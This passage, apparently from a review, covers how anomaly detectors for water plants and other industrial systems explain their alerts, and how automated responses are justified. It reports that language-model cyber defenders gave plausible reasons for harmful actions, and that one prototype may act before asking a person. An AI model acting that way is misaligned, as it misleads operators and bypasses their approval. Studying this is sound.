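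The averages leave out missed attacks, so a detector that catches only easy cases could look better than it is. Across all 156 manipulations, the right component ranked first 40 times with the CNN, 26 times with the GRU and 10 times with the autoregressive model. The neural networks still did better, but even with the CNN, an operator would see the right component first in only about a quarter of cases. The scoring is slightly strict, because when an intruder changes two components at once, only one can rank first.

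The CNN ranked the right component first more often than the GRU, but its AvgRank was worse, so when it was wrong it tended to be further off. A crew with time to check only one device might prefer the CNN, while one that can check ten would do slightly better with the GRU, provided that the GRU detects the attack.

### Why more advanced attribution methods did no better

Fung and colleagues first compared the attribution methods on artificial cases. They took normal data that the network predicted perfectly and changed one input by two standard deviations, so there was only one possible cause. Saliency maps (which multiply each input by its gradient), SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, saliency maps and SHAP placed the changed component at position 2.6 on average, while ranking by raw errors placed it at 16.4.

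The order reversed on the actual manipulations. When the CNN raised its alarm, the raw errors had an AvgRank of 0.187, compared with 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps. The raw errors also performed best for the other two networks. A vendor's demonstration with one artificial fault is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will perform during an attack.

One reason may be how the researchers had to adapt the methods. SHAP and LEMNA are designed for models with a single output, but these detectors predict dozens of readings. Following earlier work, Fung and colleagues explained only the reading with the largest error. If that reading was abnormal because of a side effect, the explanation started from the wrong reading.

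### How one attack spread before the alarm

In the attack that Fung and colleagues number 10, the intruder changes the value of the chemical sensor AIT504 to 16. This false value makes the plant shut down its reverse osmosis sequence, which removes impurities from the water. The GRU's error for AIT504 rises at once, but the average error over all components stays below the alarm threshold. As the plant reacts, more readings differ from the GRU's predictions, and the alarm goes off more than 100 seconds after the attack began.

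By then, the operator sees many abnormal readings, most of them caused by the shutdown. An explanation computed from the last 50 seconds before the alarm covers this later disturbance and misses the moment when only AIT504 was wrong. The 50 seconds before the attack would not help either, because they contain only normal data. The most informative period starts when the attack starts, because every AIT504 reading is then false and the side effects are still limited.

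Early alarms cause the opposite problem. If the detector reacts after five seconds, 45 of its 50 readings are still normal. The results for the GRU show both effects, with lower values again being better:

| Time from attack to alarm | Manipulations | Raw errors | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 steps | 38 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0.402 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 12 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
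| 100 steps or more | 36 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.124 |

When the alarm came early, LEMNA ranked the possible causes little better than chance. SHAP and saliency maps did poorly on both early and late alarms. All three methods worked well on alarms in between, but these were only 12 of the 86. Fast detection is good for the plant, but it gives the operator a less reliable list of possible causes.

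### The timing that operators cannot choose

Fung and colleagues repeated the test with an input window that began exactly when the attack began. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN improved from 0.246 to 0.112, and it became the best method for all three networks. About half of the CNN's alarms had come within the first 50 steps of the attack, when much of the input was still normal. Moving the window replaced these normal readings with false ones.

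The researchers could do this only because the datasets record when each attack started. An operator knows when the alarm went off, which may be seconds or many minutes later. The value of 0.112 is therefore what LEMNA could achieve with perfect timing, and 0.246 is closer to what an operator would get.

With the right window, LEMNA worked equally well on attacks that the CNN had missed (0.106). This suggests that after an incident, engineers could use the plant's stored readings to compute explanations for several possible starting times and compare the results with what they know about the process. They would still need a reason to suspect that something had happened.

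Waiting briefly during an incident can improve explanations. Fung and colleagues got the best results from a combination of methods 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. A system could show a provisional list at once and update it half a minute later.

### On/off actuators and small manipulations

Even with the best timing, accuracy depended on the kind of component. For LEMNA on the CNN, the AvgRank was 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, 0.085 for sensors and 0.291 for actuators with fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods fail on these valves because they treat the two states as points on a continuous scale. The methods may then calculate the effect of a valve being slightly more open, a state that never occurs in the plant's data.

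Water plants depend heavily on such valves and pumps. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on industrial controllers, classifies 19 of 36 SWaT attacks as tampering with actuators and notes that these actuators are either on or off. The weakness therefore affects more than half of the attacks in SWaT, the most popular test set.

Small manipulations were also harder to trace. The changes ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations from a component's normal average, and every method produced better rankings for larger changes. But operators need the least help with large changes, because they can easily see when a tank level jumps to an impossible value. A manipulated reading that stays within its normal range could mislead the operator and also result in a wrong explanation.

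LEMNA also did worse when several components were manipulated at once, with an AvgRank of 0.252 for the CNN compared with 0.070 for single manipulations. Some of this gap may be due to the data, since all the simulated chemical attacks changed a single component and the simulator may be easier to explain than a water plant.

### Combining several rankings

Since raw errors worked better for sensors and the other methods for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They scaled the scores from raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA so that they could add them:

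score for a sensor = raw error + saliency + LEMNA

score for an actuator = raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

The weight β makes the two attribution methods count for more when the component is an actuator. Values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best, and the researchers recommend 2.5. The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most of the times tested, including after a realistic alarm.

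The researchers chose the weight using the same attacks on which they report results, so the benefit may be smaller at another plant. However, an unweighted average also did better than the individual methods, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The saliency maps also require access to the network's internals. The combined method still produces only a list of candidates, though surveyed operators preferred 10 to 20 candidates to a shorter list with more errors.

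### ShaTS against SHAP

Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested ShaTS, which groups readings before computing Shapley values, on the SWaT attacks. Their detector found 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS ranked the right stage of the plant first in 19 of those 21, compared with 8 for ordinary SHAP. For individual components, they report 14 and 6, but their attack-by-attack results support only 13 and 5.

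That list also shows that ShaTS ranked the right component first in all eight attacks on a single sensor, but in only two of five on a single actuator. In one of the three failures, the attacked valve was not among the detector's inputs, so no explanation could have pointed to it. ShaTS ranked a manipulated component first in three of eight attacks on several components. The weaker results on actuators match the weakness that Fung and colleagues found with valves and pumps.

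In what was apparently the same attack as in the example above, ShaTS identified the falsified AIT504 sensor especially clearly, giving it 91.7% of the total importance. SHAP gave it 17.8%, just behind another sensor with 17.9%.

This comparison favours ShaTS over SHAP, but the scores are too high to expect at a new plant. The researchers trained the detector on labelled attacks and split the recording into short segments, each with a training part and a test part, so data from the same attack could appear in both training and testing. Fung and colleagues, by contrast, trained their detectors on data without attacks. The ShaTS scores are also averages over all the test data from an attack, while an operator has to act before the attack ends.

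ShaTS might help estimate when an attack started. When the researchers grouped the readings by second, it distinguished normal from anomalous seconds in the nine attacks whose beginning or end fell within the test data. But the detector looks at only ten seconds at a time, so this would work only if it raised the alarm almost immediately.

### Factorisation machines for combined attacks

SHAP scores do not show when two readings are suspicious only together. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tried to capture this. They imitate the detector around an alert with a factorisation machine, a model that has a weight for each component and another for each pair:

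prediction = constant + sum of [ weight of i × reading i ] + sum over pairs of [ weight of i and j × reading i × reading j ].

The test used an LSTM detector and averaged the explanations over the 50 steps after each alarm, so the timing was realistic. In the eight detected SWaT attacks on several components, the factorisation machine had an AvgRank of about 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP. It also ranked a manipulated component first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP.

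Over all the detected SWaT attacks, the factorisation machine had a worse AvgRank than SHAP (about 0.34 against 0.29), and every method put the right component first in less than 7% of cases. On single-component WADI attacks, the factorisation machine had a better AvgRank than SHAP but put the right component first less often (53% to 56% of cases, against 71%). An operator does not know in advance how many components an intruder has manipulated, and so cannot choose the method to suit the attack.

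Avdalović and colleagues illustrate the pair weights with an attack in which the intruder manipulated two chemical sensors. The explanation showed a strong link between the two. The link is useful, but it does not prove that both sensors were under attack, since two sensors can also be linked by measuring the same water.

### Filling in realistic readings

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, address the impossible plant states that SHAP can create. For each sensor, their method searches the normal records for periods in which the other sensors behaved much as they do now. It then borrows the missing readings from these periods:

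contribution of sensor j = average over similar normal periods of [ detector's score for the alert − score with sensor j's readings taken from that period ].

For example, if the pump is running but the reported tank level is flat, the method searches for normal periods when the pump was running and replaces the flat reading with the rising level from those periods. If the score then drops sharply, the level sensor is a strong suspect.

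The researchers tested two versions and several other methods on the SWaT attacks. The table gives the share of manipulated components that appeared near the top of the list for one of their detectors, trained only on normal data. The first row gives the share expected from choosing at random among 51 components.

| Method | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6% | 20% |
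| SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Conditional attribution, better version | 53.7% | 69.4% |

SHAP did no better than chance. ShaTS did much better than SHAP with all five detectors in the study, so its advantage does not depend on using a detector trained on the attacks. Conditional attribution did better than ShaTS, and the better version for each detector ranked between 43% and 57% of the manipulated components in its top three.

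These are the most convincing of the newer results because they cover many attacks and several detectors, and include a competitor's method. However, each period of an attack counts separately, so long attacks influence the average more than short ones. The search also depends on finding a similar normal period, and there may be no good match once a disturbance has spread through the plant and made the other readings abnormal too.

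Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They report that its results matched faults identified by experts, and that it found the sensors where the researchers had planted artificial faults. The test is useful because the data came from outside a testbed, but the faults were not cyberattacks.

### Diagnoses shown on selected attacks

Woo and colleagues tested their attack detection system, which includes a language model, on three datasets. It did well on SWaT, with an F1 of 89.2%, but found only 43% of the anomalies on WADI. They demonstrated the system's written diagnosis on a single SWaT attack, in which the intruder forces an inlet valve open until the tank overflows.

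About 250 seconds into that attack, the system described the tank level as rising and unstable, and suggested checking the inlet valve and a pump. The valve was the cause, but a crew following the advice would also have inspected a pump that nobody had manipulated. In what appears to be the same attack, ShaTS ranked the tank level first and did not include the valve in its top three. A diagnosis that compares the tank level with the valve's position may therefore find causes that a list of scores misses, though one successful example cannot show how often this happens.

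*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) treats the plant as a network of linked components and gives each possible state an "energy", which is low for normal states and high for unusual ones. A component is suspect if changing its value would strongly affect the energy. In one example, an attack makes a level sensor report a constant low value, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

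The network can show that the level, the pump and the valve are no longer consistent with each other, but its links have no direction, so it does not show which of them caused the problem. Evangelatos and colleagues infer the direction from their knowledge of the plant's control logic. An operator who knows that logic could do the same, but this step is the part of the diagnosis that requires expertise.

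On the SWaT data, they also report near-perfect scores for their method as they include more components, while the only competitor, GNNExplainer, stays near zero. This comparison provides little evidence about other methods, because GNNExplainer is designed for a different task, explaining the predictions of a trained neural network, and the study does not include SHAP, ShaTS or a ranking by raw errors.

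The studies differ as follows in the evidence they offer.

| Explanation | Attacks used to judge it | Detector had seen attacks? | Compared with raw errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attribution methods (2024) | 156 manipulations in three systems | No | Yes |
| ShaTS | 21 detected attacks on SWaT | Yes | No |
| Factorisation machine | Detected attacks on SWaT and WADI | No | No |
| Conditional attribution | The SWaT attacks, with five detectors | No | No |
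| Energy-based method | SWaT data, with one attack worked through | Not applicable | No |
| Language-model diagnosis | One selected SWaT attack | No | No |

The last column matters because a new method that beats SHAP may still not beat the ranking by raw errors. A buyer should ask the vendor for a comparison with that ranking, preferably on attacks against valves and pumps.

### Attackers can distort explanations

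An intruder who falsifies readings can also distort the explanation. Fung and colleagues compared ordinary manipulations with stealthier ones that reached the same false value in five simulated cases. With the stealthier manipulations, alarms took at least three times as long on average, and the rankings became less accurate for every network and every method. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN worsened from 0.117 to more than 0.4, while the AvgRank for the raw errors never exceeded 0.151. Five cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the results are a reason to keep the raw errors on the operator's screen even if a more advanced explanation appears beside them.

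*Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a KASTEL project with Carnegie Mellon University, aims to make detectors harder to deceive by limiting the model to physical connections that exist in the plant. The project's short description reports better resistance to evasion but gives no figures.

Until such defences have been shown to work, a component's low position on the list is not a good reason to rule it out. If the explanation identifies a pump as the cause, the operator should still check the level sensor.

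## Prototypes that explain automated responses

An explanation that identifies the right sensor isn't enough for an operator to decide whether to disconnect anything. To justify an action, a system must show that something is probably wrong, as it would for an alert, and also what the action would do to the process, why it is better than the alternatives, how likely it is to work and how to undo it. Several prototypes provide parts of this justification, but researchers have tested them mainly on recorded data and simulated networks, and almost never with the people who would approve the action.

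### A proposal to isolate a pump controller

Suppose an unfamiliar laptop has sent write commands to the water plant's pump controller, and the reported tank level stays flat while the pump runs. An AI system proposes to isolate the controller by blocking all its network traffic. This would stop further commands from the intruder, but the control room could no longer monitor the pump or change the set point. The controller would probably keep following its last instructions, so if the intruder has already raised the set point, the pump would keep filling the tank to the wrong level.

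Before approving the isolation, the operator needs to know about:

- Evidence: which commands and readings suggest an attack, and whether maintenance or a jammed sensor could explain them.
- Effect: whether the pump will stop or keep running, how soon the tank will overflow or run dry, and who depends on the water.
- Alternatives: whether it would be enough to block only the laptop or run the pump by hand.
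- Confidence: how likely an attack is and, separately, how likely isolation is to stop it.
- Reversal: who can reconnect the controller, how long that takes, and whether someone has to restart the pump on site.

An explanation of the alert covers only the evidence and part of the confidence. A rough calculation shows why the rest matters. Write p for the probability of an attack, W for the cost of isolating the controller, and D for the damage an intruder would do during a delay, such as ten minutes to check with the control room. If the attack is real, the plant will have to isolate the controller anyway, so W is wasted only on a false alarm. Isolating at once is then cheaper if

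p × D > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (W + D).

Suppose isolation costs €20,000. With the tank half empty, a ten-minute delay might cost €5,000, so immediate isolation makes sense only if an attack is more than 80% likely. If the tank is about to overflow into an electrical room and delay would cost €400,000, a 5% probability is enough. The alert and its explanation could be identical in both cases. If only one alert in a hundred is real, as in the base-rate example, the alert alone doesn't justify isolation in either case. The calculation also assumes that isolation prevents the damage, but it won't if the pump keeps following the intruder's set point.

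### How xNIDS turns explanations into blocking rules

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, built an early system that turns explanations of network alerts into firewall rules. It works in five steps:

1. Find the earlier packets that matter. The detectors judge each packet partly by those before it, so xNIDS searches for a short history that produces almost the same score.
2. Explain the score much as LIME does, but give more weight to recent packets and treat related features, such as the TCP protocol and its port numbers, as groups that the explanation can drop as a whole.
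3. Use the remaining features and packet counts to decide whether the rule should cover one connection, one computer or many computers.
4. Apply the site's own constraints. Staff can exempt critical services and choose how severe the blocks may be.
5. Write a rule with a target, an action, a priority and an expiry time, and translate it for the site's firewall.

In one example, the explanation points to connection requests from a single address. Under the most severe setting, the resulting rule drops all traffic from that address for 600 seconds.

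Wei and colleagues tested the rules on recorded attacks, with these average results:

| Setting | Attack traffic blocked | Harmless traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (malicious connections only) | 74.28% | 0.32% |
| Assertive (scope as chosen by xNIDS) | 95.72% | 1.46% |
| Aggressive (whole computers) | 97.34% | Much more, but no average given |

They then used the explanations to find out why the detector misclassified harmless traffic, and corrected some of the errors by retraining it. After retraining, the passive and assertive settings blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic. Computing an explanation usually took less than 600 milliseconds, and writing the rule took about 25 milliseconds more.

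These are good results for a firewall, but they only measure amounts of traffic. In the pump example, the 1.46% might consist of unimportant messages or include the operator's command to stop the pump. An operator can see from the rule exactly what the firewall will block, which a chart of feature scores does not show. But the rule does not include the physical effect of the block or a comparison with other actions. Undoing a block can be harder than the design suggests, because Wei and colleagues could set a custom expiry time in only one of the four firewall tools they supported. With the other three, someone would have to remember to remove the rule. No operators took part in the tests, and the researchers relied on their own views of what operators would understand.

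### Explaining defenders that learn by trial and error

Later prototypes often use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones to choose. Its choice depends on predicted future events, so an explanation that only lists input features leaves out much of the reason. An agent might isolate a controller because intruders in its training usually reached that controller three steps later. *DeepXplain* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely applied explainable reinforcement learning to cyber defence, and that the resulting systems are often hard to validate and trust.

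In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied agents that attack networks in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator. They tracked how each agent's estimates of the long-term value of its actions changed during training. These changes showed that a common training technique could make learning worse in large networks, a problem that was not visible in the total reward. The method could help developers catch an agent that collects points by repeating useless actions. The researchers expect it to work for defending agents too, but they have not tested it with practitioners. It also produces a training history, which would not help an operator make a decision about a pump.

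*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to what that operator needs. The system trains one agent to stop threats and another to oppose unjustified disruption. Both must follow a roadmap from alert to containment that requires certain evidence along the way. The operator's screen shows the competing actions, the evidence for and against them, how strongly the agents disagree, and the projected downsides and benefits of each action. The only item on the pump operator's list that is clearly missing is how to undo the action.

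The system decides whether to involve a person by calculating

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence,

where the weights add up to 1. A person takes over if the score is too low or the agents disagree too much. The score measures the system's internal reliability and not whether anyone understands the explanation. Its parts also work against each other, since clarity rises when a few features dominate and completeness rises when contributions are more varied. Neither condition for involving a person depends directly on how much harm a wrong action could do. In the published procedure, moreover, the system "simulates or executes" each action before it calculates the score, so a person might be asked about an isolation that has already happened.

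The evaluation used CICIoT2023, the dataset of recorded attacks on connected devices. The system raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. At that rate, the million daily events in the base-rate example would still produce about 18,000 false alarms for ten attacks. The result applies only to detection, because recorded traffic cannot react to containment. Zhang and colleagues leave tests of operators' decision times and overrides to future work.

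### Language models that propose or take action

The prototype most like the pump example is *L2M-AID* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which combines a language model that interprets alerts with agents that learn how to respond. The agents' reward weights the stability of the physical process twice as heavily as security. On replayed data from the SWaT water treatment testbed, the system took 28.6 seconds on average to respond correctly, compared with 125.4 seconds for a single learning agent. In an artificial attack, it isolated a controller in under 30 seconds and, according to the researchers, prevented an overflow.

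L2M-AID also scored 8.9 for process stability, against 4.2 for the single agent. But the tank levels in a recording stay the same whatever the system does, so it is unclear how this score could reflect the effect of an isolation. Xu and colleagues leave explaining the agents' decisions to future work. An operator who found the controller disconnected would therefore have a summary of the suspected attack but no explanation of why isolation was better than blocking one laptop.

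Language models can easily explain their actions, but they may give sensible reasons for bad ones. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tested several models in CAGE 4, a simulated network defence exercise, and grouped the reasons they gave. The reasons formed an orderly strategy, which included setting decoys when nothing looked suspicious. Yet against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting a few computers, a language-model defender did worse than no defender. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date, but current models may still give good reasons for actions that work badly.

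A prediction is easier to check than a reason. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives its reason for each recovery action and predicts the alerts that should follow. If the actual alerts differ greatly, it revises its hypothesis about the attack. In the pump example, the system might predict that the strange commands will stop within a minute of blocking the laptop. If they continue, the operator can infer that the intruder probably has another way in.

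Other programs can check a proposal before it reaches the operator. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks response plans against an organisation's rules, because a plausible plan may still break them, for example by restoring a computer before investigators have examined it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) predicts what a command would do to a power grid, refuses it if it would overload a line or cut off part of the grid, and names the limit it would break. In simulation, it blocked every unsafe command when its model matched the grid, but let through almost a third of them when the lines could carry 20% less than in the model. The commands came from a random generator, not a language model.

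The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a rare test with practitioners. On-call engineers resolved hard incidents in 94.85% less time when they used Nissist, an assistant that recommends steps for resolving incidents. This figure does not show whether the engineers noticed when a recommended step was wrong.

| Work | Test environment | What it measured | Did operators take part? |
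|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Recorded network traffic | Traffic blocked, delay, quality of explanations | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Simulated networks, with attacking agents | Changes during training | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded traffic from connected devices | Detection errors, internal reliability | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Replayed water-plant data and artificial attacks | Detection, response time, process stability | No |
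| *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* | Simulated network | Availability of services, running time | No |
| Rafy | Simulated power grid | Unsafe commands released | No |
| Nissist | Incident-response tasks | Time to resolve an incident | Yes, on-call engineers |

### What simulations can and cannot show

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same attack thousands of times and try actions that would be dangerous in a plant. This is a good way to compare defenders and find serious failures, such as a defender that does more harm than good.

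However, the simulated networks are small. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses two earlier CAGE exercises, each with 13 computers and 100 time steps. In the simpler one, the defender has 54 possible actions: wait, monitor the network, or analyse, clean, restore or set a decoy on any of the 13 computers. Some of the computers belong to an "operational" part of the network, but the exercises do not simulate pumps or tanks, so they can show how a wrong action affects the score but not how it would affect a town's water supply.

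A digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular system, can be more realistic. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses one to replay the suspected attack and check recovery actions. The twin must be updated as the real system changes, which *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a doctoral thesis, lists as a problem that needs more research. For practical reasons, the thesis did not include tests in a working network. Rafy's results show how much can go wrong when the model is inaccurate. Even a perfect twin could not show whether a tired operator would spot a bad proposal unless operators took part in the test.

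### The dispute over speed and approval

Supporters of automatic response argue that human approval often comes too late. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out that analysis too slow to help stop an attack is useful mainly for investigating it afterwards. They want explanations to become signals that other programs can read, such as a measure of uncertainty. This makes sense for a mobile network under radio jamming, where no person could react in time.

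Critics of unapproved automated action worry that it could disrupt essential services. Zhang and colleagues, who design autonomous defences, warn that a false alarm in a power grid or water plant can cause as much disruption as an attack. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) interprets NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) as limiting automated containment to actions that operators have vetted.

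Human approval is not a reliable safeguard either. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, lists fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust and unclear responsibility among the reasons approval can fail. It recommends showing approvers the scope of the change, any failed checks, the uncertainty and the conditions for reversing the change. It also warns that frequent requests with little information make approval routine. The survey found no study devoted mainly to the long-term effects of such agents on the people who work with them.

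Many designers compromise by automating only actions that staff can reverse, but they differ on whether an analyst must approve them. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) automates reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires an analyst to countersign such actions.

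Reversibility is also a poor guide in a plant if it refers only to the network. Xu and colleagues restrict their system to reversible containment, which includes isolating a controller. Staff can reconnect the controller in minutes, but if isolating it causes an overflow, they cannot undo that. Designers should therefore also ask whether the physical process can recover from the action.

The main options compare as follows.

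| Design | Works best when | Main danger | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Harm develops slowly enough for a person to check | Approval comes too late or becomes routine | Refusing a wrong proposal |
| Pre-authorised limits with later review | Actions are small and temporary, and staff have tested their effects | Errors add up, or the limits no longer fit the plant | Reversing mistakes and adjusting the limits |
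| Automatic return to a safe state | Harm could follow within seconds and the plant has a tested safe state | An intruder triggers the shutdown on purpose | Finding the cause before restarting |

A water plant can combine all three. It could let the AI block an unfamiliar laptop for ten minutes without approval, since the control room would keep its own connection to the pump. The AI would need approval to isolate the controller, in line with official advice to keep a person involved in active control. The plant would have to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers the request. A float switch wired directly to the pump would stop it when the tank is full, whatever the AI or the intruder does.

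The float switch also makes it more practical to wait for an operator's approval. If it reduces the cost of a ten-minute delay from €400,000 to €5,000, immediate isolation is justified only when the probability of an attack is at least 80%, up from 5%. In most cases the operator would then have time to read the explanation and send someone to check the tank.

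## Interviews and surveys of analysts and plant operators

Most designers decide for themselves what an explanation should contain, but a smaller group of researchers has asked the people who handle the alerts. Their interviews and surveys are good evidence of what irritates practitioners and why they abandon tools. They are much weaker evidence of what helps, because an operator can ask for an explanation, like it, and still approve isolating the wrong controller.

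### Complaints about false alarms

In 2013, intruders planted malware at the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A newly installed detector raised an alarm, and the company's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore passed it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. They add that most SOCs avoid automatic responses that could disrupt business, because staff distrust tools that raise so many false alarms.

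In a survey of 20 SOC practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms and two disagreed. Eighteen thought that detection and first analysis need a human. Only five said that their tools frequently miss attacks, but people who work from alerts have few ways of finding out about attacks their tools missed.

The survey had not distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, which are correct alarms about legitimate activity. When Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, the interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. This may explain why Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem.

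From these interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a good alarm: reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. For benign triggers, useful context includes working hours and any old systems the organisation has decided to tolerate. Explainability would not solve the other problems the interviewees described, such as loosely written detection rules and tools they could not adapt to their own network.

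### Four explanations shown to 18 practitioners

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, asked specifically about machine learning and its explanations. Between November 2021 and September 2022, they interviewed 18 people for about an hour each. They recruited ten through the freelance marketplace Upwork, seven through personal contacts and one through Twitter. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. Because of privacy law, the researchers did not recruit in mainland China or the European Economic Area, so the sample excludes the region where the AI Act applies.

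The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and adapted the examples to each person's work.

| Explanation | Example | Called it helpful, of 18 | Had met it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file is malicious because it contacts a known attacker's server | 15 | 3 |
| Prediction confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 | 3 |
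| Highlighted history | The file appeared in these earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

Nearly all participants approved of all four explanations, which makes the ratings hard to use. It is easy to call an idea helpful in an interview, and few participants had worked with the explanations they praised. Two thought none of the four would meet their needs.

Mink and colleagues conclude that effectiveness still matters to most practitioners, above all the number of false alarms. Researchers who develop explanations for security tools have often assumed instead that practitioners reject machine learning mainly because it is opaque. The study's counts do not rank effectiveness above usability, since ten participants named each as a factor in choosing tools. The evidence for giving false alarms priority is what participants said about their consequences. One manager said that customers annoyed by a tool's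 false-alarm rate will "immediately throw it out". Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and a second tool may catch them.

Participants did not want to replace their existing rules with machine learning. Ten used both, and six said machine learning should not be used alone. One researcher estimated that rules handle more than 90% of detection in industry, with models used for the subtler patterns. Only four participants considered a tool's resistance to attackers when choosing it.

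### When rules are hard to read

Seven participants found rule-based tools usable, while thirteen found machine learning tools hard to use. However, two also described problems with rules. According to one manager, analysts who cannot interpret an alert ask who wrote the rule and then look for that person.

A researcher who maintained both kinds of detector checked each by running it on historical data to see whether it raised false alarms. Reading a rule was not enough to find its errors.

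Two complaints are weak evidence, but the problem is plausible in a plant. An engineer might write a rule that combines twelve conditions on pumps, valves and levels, then leave the company a few years later. The rule would still technically be an intrinsic explanation, but a night-shift operator might not understand it. A regulator who assumed that all rules are interpretable would miss this problem.

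### Context, next steps and the fear of being misled

Ten participants would use an explanation to check whether the model was right, and nine would use one to understand the security event itself. Most technical work serves only the first purpose. One manager compared a machine learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what.

For the stuck water level, a chart of scores would help the analyst check the model. To understand the event, the analyst would want to know whether the same thing happened last month and what the laptop did before it contacted the controller. 15 of the 18 participants also called highlighted features helpful, so practitioners probably want this context as well as the highlighted features.

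Participants had specific preferences about which similar cases they were shown. One manager wanted examples from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers tend to reuse methods within a campaign. A developer said that examples from around the world had confused people, and preferred cases from the customer's own environment. Others asked for a timeline connecting events, a way to ask questions in ordinary language, and a record of how colleagues had handled similar alerts.

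There is less support for recommending next steps than for providing context. The request came mainly from one manager, who wanted to know which addresses and ports to block. The same manager considered such advice riskier than a general explanation, because a wrong step can make matters worse. Another manager expected it to duplicate or contradict the SOC's playbooks, the written procedures its leadership had already reviewed.

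Participants also disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would send everything below 70% confidence to a person for investigation, and thought a percentage was easy to explain to executives. A researcher said a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous, because they want to be either right or wrong. Nobody mentioned confidence scores as a way to understand an event.

Several interviewees feared that explanations would create work or cause mistakes. A developer warned against overloading analysts with information. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade someone to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. One analyst suggested warning users that the machine can be wrong and showing them the inconsistencies in its evidence.

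A manager said that nobody reacts to an alert without investigating it. If so, a wrong explanation would mostly waste time, and a good one would be useful only if it shortened the investigation. Mink and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long the whole task takes. But the manager's account is hard to reconcile with Ndichu and colleagues' report that analysts skim alerts. Managers may describe the procedure they wrote rather than what analysts do.

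### Seven practitioners rate imperfect lists of suspects

Fung and colleagues tested attribution methods and also asked seven industrial practitioners whether a list of suspect components would be useful even if it sometimes omitted the real cause. They recruited by email and LinkedIn and offered a $5 gift card. Two worked with electric power, one supervised ground control for unmanned vehicles, and the others included a consultant and a head of security in manufacturing and distribution. All seven had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine learning for it.

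The respondents saw sample output for an attack on the SWaT water testbed, with the sensors and actuators listed in order of attribution score. The researchers varied the length of the list and its miss rate, the share of attacks where the manipulated component would not appear on the list. Respondents rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the average ratings, with miss rates in brackets.

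| Components listed | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

For a list of five, the rating rose from 1.57 to 2.57 to 4.14 as the miss rate fell from 50% to 30% to 10%. The full list of 34 always includes the cause, but it received a rating of only 2.43. Respondents still preferred it to every list with a high miss rate.

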